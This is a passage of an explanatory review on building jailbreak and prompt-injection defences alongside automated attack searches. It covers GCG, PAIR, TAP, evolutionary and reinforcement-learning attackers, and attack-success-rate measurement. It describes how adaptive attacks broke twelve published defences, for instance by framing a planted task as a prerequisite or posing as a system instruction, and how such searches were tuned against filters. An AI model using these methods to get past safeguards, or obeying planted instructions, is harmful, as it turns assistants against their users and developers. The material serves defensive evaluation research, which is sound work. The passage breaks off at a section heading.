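# Developing jailbreak defences alongside automated attacks, and testing them in a closed loop

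## Jailbreaks, defences and automated attack search

In closed-loop evaluation, developers test a defence against jailbreaks by running an automated search for attacks on it, revising the defence based on the results, and running the search again. The defences protect large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a phishing site or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) calls a person who uses a jailbreak an adversarial user.

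In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions turn the model against its user's intent. For example, an assistant might be summarising a person's inbox when it reads a message with a planted order to forward the rest to a stranger, which makes the user the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes prompt injections, where an outsider works against the user, from jailbreaks, where the user works against the model's designer. Jailbreaks mostly yield content that is dangerous to the public, while injections leak a particular person's data, delete files or send emails that nobody authorised.

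Papers differ in how they use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker that OpenAI built, uses "direct prompt injection" for chats in which the attacker edits one message to override a higher-priority instruction. This is close to a jailbreak when the attacker is the user and the instruction comes from the developer.

### Where a defence can sit

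A defence is any measure meant to block such attacks. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) lists defences in the model's training, in its prompt, and in guardrails around it.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests, or collect successful attacks and train it to resist them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two prompt injection defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, train the model on attacks that come partly from hand-written rules and partly from optimisation.

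A prompt defence adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. Spotlighting marks the untrusted content, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the input ends with the request.

Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it, so an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model. Llama Guard, for example, classifies responses, and the system replaces undesirable ones with a refusal. *Claudini* (2026) describes GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that uses a written safety policy to label messages safe or unsafe.

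All of these defences can also over-refuse, meaning they refuse or block legitimate requests. A filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak but make the product useless. *GPT-Red* therefore requires a model under prompt injection to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's original task.

### What the attacker is allowed

An attack's success or failure means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, controls and observes, what resources it may use, and what counts as success. What the attacker knows usually depends on its access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, because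 some services return the probability of each possible token and others return only the finished text.

An attacker's control can be narrow. In the email and calendar scenarios of *GPT-Red*, the attacker edits only one tool response, such as the body of an email or the description of an event.

The search budget is the number of queries, the computation or the time that an attack may use on each goal, where a goal is one harmful request or one injected task. Researchers disagree about how large it should be. Many evaluations fix a modest number of queries. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plentiful computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that if a cluster of GPUs can break a defence in 24 hours, its security does not come from computational hardness.

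Finally, a judge, which can be a model, a program or a person, must decide whether an attack succeeded. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases. A rule-based check wrongly reported a jailbreak for 23% of the harmless responses, and one small classifier missed 74% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the jailbreaks, so their published success rates are probably too low.

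### The search loop

An attack search is an automated procedure that scores a target's responses and uses the scores to propose better inputs. Nasr and colleagues find that most successful attacks repeat the same four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best, and update whatever generates the next batch. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. Evaluators want such a search because fixed collections of old attacks make defences look stronger than they are. The main families of search differ in how they carry out the four steps.

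Gradient methods came to prominence in 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, attached a suffix, a short run of extra tokens, to a harmful request and searched for the suffix most likely to make the model open its answer by agreeing. The score is a loss,

L = −log P(agreeing opening | request and suffix),

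which falls as the opening becomes more probable. To propose changes, GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacement tokens at every position of the suffix. It draws a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, computes the exact loss of each, keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from there. On the open model Vicuna this produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. GCG needs white-box access to search, but its suffixes can transfer: those from open models succeeded on up to 84% of tests against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though on only 2.1% against Claude. The method now has more than 30 descendants, and the researchers behind *Claudini* have since set AI agents to writing new ones. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless consider current gradient attacks unreliable and prefer to search over ordinary text.

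Later in 2023 Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which needs only black-box access. One language model, the attacker, writes a candidate prompt. The target answers, the judge scores the answer, and the attacker reads the whole exchange before writing the next candidate. The only update is the longer conversation history. The team ran 30 conversations in parallel, each up to three rounds long, so each goal took at most 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna-13B, where GCG reached 56% with about 256,000 queries per goal. It succeeded on 48% of goals against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2.

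Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), from Mehrotra and colleagues, adds a selection step that PAIR lacks. The attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model discards those unlikely to work before they are sent to the target. The target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth. PAIR corresponds to a single chain of the tree. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with 28.8 queries on average, while the best earlier method reached 60% with 37.7. Branching accounts for most of the gain in success. With only one variation per round, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's,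 but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts. *AutoDAN* (2023) gives each prompt a fitness score, and fitter prompts are more likely to become parents. Pairs of parents exchange sentences (crossover), and some of the offspring are reworded further (mutation). Selecting only for fitness tends to make the prompts alike. To counter this, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores prompts in an archive, a grid whose rows and columns are kinds of harm and styles of attack, with one prompt in each cell. A language model mutates a prompt from one cell to suit another, and a judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the one already in that cell to decide which to keep. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. That percentage counts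 only prompts the search had kept, so it should not be compared with PAIR's figure, which is a share of goals. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets a cell hold several prompts and adds any that passes a fixed threshold.

Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's weights. PAIR starts from scratch on each goal, whereas reinforcement learning trains one attacker model on many goals, so that what works on one can help with the next. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2022 that used a toxicity classifier as the reward. Recent methods mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the steps for prompt injection. The attacker model samples a group of candidates for one task, each candidate goes into the content the target reads, and each receives a reward of 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the candidates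 that score above their group's average more likely. *PISmith* (2026) does this with only black-box access.

Training an attacker has two recurring problems. The attacker can settle into a narrow, repetitive set of successful strings, and against a robust target it may never start learning. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) points out that when every candidate in every group scores zero, none beats the average, so the training has nothing to reinforce. With GPT-Red, OpenAI trains the attacker and defenders at the same time, rewarding the attacker for causing valid failures and the defenders for resisting.

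### Counting successes

The usual measure of all these methods, and of the defences they face, is the attack success rate (ASR). Two different quantities share the name. Take n goals with N attempts on each:

ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ (n × N)

ASR per goal = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ n

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the two measures together, along with a variant that counts a goal as reached if any of several kinds of attack succeeds. The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published figures give a share of goals.

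The gap between the two can be very large. Suppose each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. All of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. A report could truthfully put the ASR at 1% per attempt or at 63% per goal with a budget of 100 attempts. In general, with probability p per attempt and K attempts,

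P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the answer is about 60% at 90 attempts, which is also PAIR's budget, and 98% at 392.

A 2023 paper reported success rates against Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had drawn 392 responses per goal and could succeed with any of them, while GCG got a single response at the end of its search, so the two percentages measured different things. Drawing many responses can also produce successes without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. Their strictest judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success on half the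 requests. Some of the outputs were incoherent, and an informal check by hand put the share nearer 42%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that no attempt affects another. Neither holds for a real search. Goals vary in difficulty: if one goal in 100 always falls and the other 99 never do, the per-attempt rate is again 1%, but the per-goal rate stays at 1% however long the attacker tries. And the attacker learns. PAIR's fiftieth prompt may build on earlier refusals, so its chance is not that of the first. The exact expression replaces p with p_t, the chance of success on attempt t given that all the earlier ones failed:

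P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_K).

If each attempt in an automated attack search has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time. This rises to 78% if the chance per attempt doubles to 2% after 50 failures, and falls to 18% if the search gets stuck after 20 attempts and keeps rephrasing an idea that doesn't work. The success rate on first attempts therefore cannot predict how often a search will succeed, and evaluators have to run the search for the full number of attempts they want to assess.

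Even the ranking of attacks can depend on how many responses each is allowed. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a fixed fictional template one response per goal and a rewriting search up to 25. The search reached 64% of goals and the template 32%. When they allowed each at most five responses, which also cut the search from five starting points to one, the template reached 66% and the search 16%. They recommend plotting the share of goals reached against the number of requests, so that readers can see how many requests it takes to break a defence.

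## Why a defence must be tested against attacks made for it

Researchers often test a defence with a static evaluation: they send it a fixed set of jailbreaks or injections and count how many succeed. The set usually comes from earlier papers, so each input in it once worked against some older model. The case for also writing new attacks, aimed at the defence in question, has two premises and a conclusion:

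1. The attacker acts after the developer has fixed the defence, and can study it before choosing an input.
2. The attacker can choose from an open-ended set of inputs.
3. Blocking known inputs is therefore weak evidence that the defence will block inputs chosen in response to it.

In the extreme case, a filter could store the test set and block exactly those inputs. Its attack success rate on the test would be 0%, but a small change of wording would get past it. A developer who keeps adjusting a prompt or a classifier until it stops a public collection of attacks is unintentionally moving closer to such a filter.

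Fixed tests work well enough for many products because the users are not looking for failures. A tester samples typical inputs, measures how often the system fails and expects a similar rate in use. An attacker ignores the typical inputs and hunts for the exception. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but one failure may be all an attacker needs. One common definition of robustness therefore uses the worst input within the attacker's reach:

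average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary input and y is the correct output. The altered input x′ ranges over everything the threat model permits, and the loss L grows as the model's output gets worse. A static evaluation takes the maximum over a handful of x′ chosen before the defence existed, so its result can't exceed the true value. Researchers on image classifiers usually keep the allowed set small by limiting how far each pixel may change, but a jailbreak can be any text that fits into the model's input.

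The premise that the attacker can study the defence goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system, so security has to rest on a key that its owners can change. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker cannot see the model's weights. A developer may still keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

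### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned most of this from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices but a classifier mislabels them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a later team got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference.

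By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences from recent top conferences and got past all of them with techniques already in the literature. The defenders had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how it needed to change for the new one.

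The Odds are Odd, one of the thirteen, provides an example of such a change. The defence adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift, because scores for ordinary images stay roughly stable while scores for adversarial ones move. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the standard attacks are detectable for one of two reasons. Some stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between classes that noise flips it back. Others continue until the classifier is abnormally confident. The team instead took a real image from another class and altered the attack image until its scores matched the real one's. The defence then caught 17% of attacks in its simpler setting. When the team also averaged over the noise while searching for the attack image, the defence caught none.

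The team at first expected another defence to hold. It used one detector per class to reject suspicious images, and its designers had written an adaptive attack specifically for it. That attack tried to fool every detector at once, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. When the team corrected the attack's objective, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Even an adaptive attack designed in good faith can therefore be too weak to show how robust a defence is.

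Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They recommend running old attacks only as a sanity check. They also claim that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. As evidence, they cite results from AutoAttack, a standard battery of image attacks, which researchers had run on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand. AutoAttack succeeded only partially against two of the four, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely against both.

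That claim matters for a closed loop, where most of the attacking is automatic. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) answers it in part. It breaks existing adaptive attacks into reusable components and uses a program to search for a combination suited to each defence. On 24 defences, the program's attacks matched or beat AutoAttack's, and for 10 of the models they found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. A program can therefore do some of the adapting, but people supplied the components, and a defence with a new kind of weakness might need a new component.

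Testers must also adapt their attacks again whenever the defence changes. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attack on a modified defence counts as adaptive only if it takes account of the modification. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examines Sabre, an image defence accepted at a major security conference. Sabre's designers claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defence. Carlini found a bug in the evaluation code, changed one line, and reduced the accuracy under attack to 0%. The designers responded by adding a component, which contained a second bug. After Carlini changed one more line, the accuracy fell below that of a baseline model.

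*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds that, after more than a decade of work on image defences, a few survive adaptive tests, but with drawbacks. The main one is adversarial training, in which developers generate fresh attacks while the model trains. It reduces accuracy on normal images and scales poorly to large models, and its protection does not carry over to other threat models.

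### Twelve defences for language models

Much of the work on language models began without these lessons. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that LLM defences were in this respect evaluated less well than image defences had been ten years earlier. Most papers tested a defence by replaying a fixed set of old prompts or by running a generic search such as GCG, with a small compute budget and without adapting it to the defence. The team took 12 published defences and chose the attack that looked most likely to work against each one.

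The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompts:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which uses an optimised piece of text to ward off jailbreaks.
- **Training on existing attacks:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON, which rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

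The team attacked the defences with gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and human attackers. In the reinforcement learning runs, an attacker model with no safety training had 32 sessions per goal, each with five attempts, and learned from the scores. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the team gave it the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new injections at each step, based on earlier ones and the target's responses. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a simple success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search could use up to 800 queries per goal, and the success rates below are per goal.

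Most of the injection defences were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant uses email, calendars and chat while an attacker plants text in what it reads. Under AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, ASRs with Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. The search raised both above 95%. The team saw no difference between the attacks that beat these prompts and those that worked with no defence. Many presented the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user had asked, and repeating the user's request does not counter this. Against RPO, which was tested on jailbreaks, reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98% and gradient-based attacks reached 96%.

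Defences that trained the model on existing attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack achieved 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every goal and against StruQ in every case the team tried. Those against StruQ often presented the planted text as an instruction from the system.

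The search received each of the four filters' verdicts and confidence scores after every attempt against it. Its success rate exceeded 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor and reached 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, such as a company policy about logging calendar changes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block much real correspondence. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

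The secret-knowledge defences are the most direct test of Kerckhoffs's principle. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attacker model's first attempts were crude and all failed, so an evaluator who stopped early would have recorded the defence as strong. Partway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

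MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from planted text. The search reached an attack success rate of 76% against MELON without any information about how it worked. When the team supplied MELON's paper and code, the search soon produced injections that told the assistant to carry out the attacker's task unless it was asked for a summary. These raised the success rate to 95%, so keeping the mechanism secret had lowered it by only 19 percentage points.

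The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. They did not know which model they faced or whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

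On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% with its 800 queries, and the humans collectively succeeded on 100%. The humans had an advantage, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search had a single run with no restart. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, a developer who relied on this search alone would have marked nearly a third of the scenarios as safe when people had already broken them. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs were far better than people at finding attacks.

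Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not comparable across defences. They followed each original paper's setup, so the benchmarks, goals and definitions of success differ. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not show that it is a better defence than Circuit Breakers, at 100%. Their claim is that the original tests made weak defences look strong.

The results also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search reached 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, well short of the headline figures. The study also excluded defences such as CaMeL, in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted content. Planted text cannot alter that plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, but excluding them means that the study covers only defences that try to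 recognise or resist hostile text.

### Attacks written for one model

The 12 defences differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of each increase came from adapting the attack and how much from a larger budget. A smaller experiment by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), keeps the model and the benchmark fixed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was much more robust to AgentDojo's existing attacks than its predecessor was.

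CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and measured success on the rest, so they could not have achieved their results by tailoring the text to individual test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments (travel, Slack and banking), which suggests that someone could prepare them without knowing much about the target system.

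CAISI also repeated the attacks, and the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so the lower rate suggests that the attacks consistently failed on some tasks. The tasks also differed in how much they would harm a victim. One sent a harmless email, while another ran a malicious program on the user's computer, and the average doesn't show which of the dangerous tasks succeeded.

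### Whether the assumed attacker is too strong

Someone who wants to hijack a stranger's email assistant may not have a GPU cluster or a copy of the defence, or even know that a defence exists. A post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer hardware researchers, argues that attackers vary widely, so reviewers shouldn't dismiss a defence just because it fails against the strongest ones. On this view, most systems will rarely face attackers as strong as those in the results above.

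The evidence gives little reason to rely on attackers lacking knowledge of a defence or needing many queries to beat it. The contestants knew nothing about the defences and still beat them, and the search reached a 76% success rate against MELON without any information about it. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. If others can copy a successful attack, only one attacker needs the skill to find it.

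A better reason for the objection is that a real attacker may get less feedback. The search used each filter's confidence score and the contestants watched the assistant at work, but someone who plants text in an email may never learn what happened to it. An attacker can get around this by practising on a copy of the filter. Nasr and colleagues ran PromptGuard on a server they rented, and anyone else could do the same. That is harder with a proprietary service such as Model Armor, and attacks found on a copy may not work against a system that combines the filter with an unknown model.

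A developer who means to defend only against a weaker attacker can say so in the threat model. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits that the defence's designers stated. If a company claims only that its filter withstands people who have 50 queries and see no scores, evaluators should look for the best attack possible within those limits. The test is still adaptive, but the attacker has less access. The only restriction that Carlini and colleagues reject outright is the assumption that the attacker is unaware of the defence. They consider resisting such an attacker the bare minimum.

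The other objection is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker gets through, because it makes attacks slower and more expensive. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors "useful—but limited", since filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their AgentDojo results, all from the same search, show how much harder each defence made the attack and what the user lost by having it.

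| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search ASR | Median queries | User tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: search ASR | Median queries | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% | 38 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% | 81 | 42% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
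| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% | 76 | 61% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

The medians cover only the goals on which the search succeeded, so they understate the effort needed for the harder goals. For Protect AI, the team also left out some goals that the filter made impossible.

With Gemini, PIGuard hindered the attacker more than any other defence. The ASR fell from 100% to 71%, and a successful attack took 46 queries instead of 13. But a program can easily make 46 queries, and the assistant completed little more than half as many of its users' tasks as before. Spotlighting with GPT-5 Mini looks like a better trade-off, with an ASR of 47% instead of 75% and no loss of usefulness. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search budget would close that gap. They may be right, since results varied widely between runs of the search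 and they ran it only once per scenario, but they did not test this.

The claim that a defence makes attacks harder has some support, but it needs to be tested with adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with every defence in the table, and also with no defence. A developer who had only that result could not tell Spotlighting and Protect AI apart. Spotlighting seems to have helped against the adaptive search, but the search did slightly better with Protect AI in place than with no defence.

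## Ways of developing a defence together with its attacker

Developers can use the worst input an attacker can find for training as well as for testing. For image classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the worst-case loss L that defines robustness, except that the developer now chooses θ, the model's weights. The attacker's altered input is x + δ, where x is an ordinary image with the correct label y, and S contains every change δ that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even that loss small. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial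 Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Huang and colleagues first formulated adversarial training this way in 2015, and the method of Mądry's team became the standard one.

That method solves the inner problem again at every training step. For each image in a batch, the program runs several steps of a gradient search against the current weights to find a damaging δ. It then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, an update computed at the worst δ reduces the inner maximum itself. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the team's experiments.

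A developer who trains on precomputed attacks solves a different problem:

min over θ of: average over i of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

This objective replaces the maximum with fixed changes δᵢ that were found earlier, against older weights. Once training updates the weights, a different change may do the most damage, and the objective doesn't account for it. Suppose a chatbot complies with 60% of harmful requests framed as fiction and 40% of those framed as role-play, and the developer has collected only fiction prompts. Training might cut the first figure to 5% and leave the second unchanged. The ASR measured on the collection would then be 5% per prompt, but an attacker who switched to role-play would still succeed 40% of the time.

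Mądry and colleagues' measurements show how much testing on a fixed set of attacks can overstate a network's robustness. Their trained network labelled 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. Attacks computed on a copy of the network with only ordinary training reduced its accuracy to 86.0%, and attacks computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. The same seven-step search, run on the network itself, reduced it to 50.0%.

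A weak search inside the loop is not enough either. When the team trained networks on attacks from a single gradient step and allowed large changes to the images, the networks fitted those attacks and had no resistance to a search with more steps. When the search was strong, networks too small to withstand it assigned every image to the same class. A language model can fail in a similar way by refusing every request.

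For language models the inner maximum runs over any text that fits in the prompt, so it costs far more to approximate. GCG is expensive even when it runs once per goal, and a developer would have to repeat the search throughout training. Some earlier attempts needed hours for a single attack, according to Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Researchers therefore often train an attacker model, which can write a new attack in one pass, and use it in place of the search. Developers have several ways to connect the attacker's changes to the defender's:

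| Coupling | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The defence | After each round of collecting attacks |
| Co-training | An attacker model and a separate defender model | In short alternating phases, or both at every step |
| Self-play | One model that plays both roles | At every step |
| Learning after deployment | Rules or filters around the model, or the model itself | After attacks on the live system |

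### Patching with collected attacks

In patching, developers collect attacks from human testers or an automated search, train the model to resist them, and start collecting again. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual automated version, in which developers train an attacker against the current model, train the model on the attacker's prompts, and repeat until neither improves much.

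Patching is the simplest way to run a defence and its attacker together. Only one model trains at a time, and the collection can include attacks that people invented and no attacker model would have written. Patching relies on the defence generalising from the collected attacks to others, which Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed to do when Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Liu and colleagues add that each side overfits to a fixed opponent. The attacker refines attacks that the next version of the model will already resist, and the defender always trains against attacks from the previous round.

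The difference between patching and co-training is partly a matter of how much one side changes before the other is updated. In patching, the attacker may finish its whole run before the defence changes. In co-training, the gap is a few updates or none, so the defender trains on attacks aimed at something close to its current weights.

### Co-training step by step in AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* introduces AdvGRPO, a co-training method from a team at Microsoft that builds on the GRPO algorithm. The attacker is trained alone first because an untrained attacker seldom succeeds. If the two models began together, the defender would get nearly the maximum reward for every response and learn little. The team therefore started by training attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1. With a single prompt per goal, the open model Qwen2.5-14B got harmful answers on 23% of goals from a standard list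 before this training and 79% after 200 steps. Removing a model's own safety training was a poor substitute, because it makes the model willing to attack but doesn't teach it how. A version of Llama 3.1 8B altered in this way succeeded on only 14% of goals.

The models then learn from rollouts, which are practice conversations. The attacker receives a harmful goal and an instruction naming a strategy, then writes a prompt, and the defender answers. In multi-turn training, the attacker reads each answer before writing its next prompt. The conversation lasts up to three turns and ends early if the attack has clearly succeeded. A comparable method, SEMA, has the attacker write all its turns in advance, so it cannot react to a refusal. AdvGRPO scores each turn separately, so training can credit a good second prompt even if the third one fails.

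GRPO compares several attempts at the same goal, eight in the single-turn case, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where r is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts earn 0.9 and the other six earn 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35. The two good attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6.

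GPT-4.1 supplies the rewards. It rates how far the defender's response does what the harmful goal asked (a), how harmful the content is (c) and how detailed it is (d), each from 0 to 10. The attack reward is

a × (c + d) / 200.

A response with a = 8, c = 6 and d = 9 gives the attacker a score of 0.6, and a response that ignores the goal gives it 0, regardless of length. The attacker also receives a score for its prompt, which must be faithful to the goal, follow the assigned strategy and be coherent. A few fixed rules guard against tricks that fool the judge.

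AdvGRPO computes a separate advantage for each of these scores, adds the advantages with chosen weights (1 for the attack reward, 0.5 for the prompt score), and rescales the result across the batch. If it added the raw scores instead, and the attack reward ranged from 0 to 1 within a group while the prompt score ranged only from 0.80 to 0.84, differences in the prompt score would hardly affect the sum.

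Co-training then begins with a Qwen2.5-7B defender and an attacker of 7 or 14 billion parameters. The attacker trains for ten steps while the defender stays frozen, and then they swap. On harmful goals, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attack reward. A defender trained only on this reward could earn a perfect score by refusing everything, so half of its training requests are benign, and on those it earns more for relevant and detailed answers. Training lasts up to 500 steps. The team keeps the defender checkpoint from when the attacker's reward levels off, since further training risks overfitting the defender to that attacker.

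AdvGRPO trains two models and uses a third to judge them. The team fitted the two onto four A100 GPUs by training small add-on sets of weights, but every rollout also requires calls to GPT-4.1. AdvGRPO supports multi-turn attackers, but the defenders in the published results trained only against attackers that send one prompt.

### One model in both roles, or two

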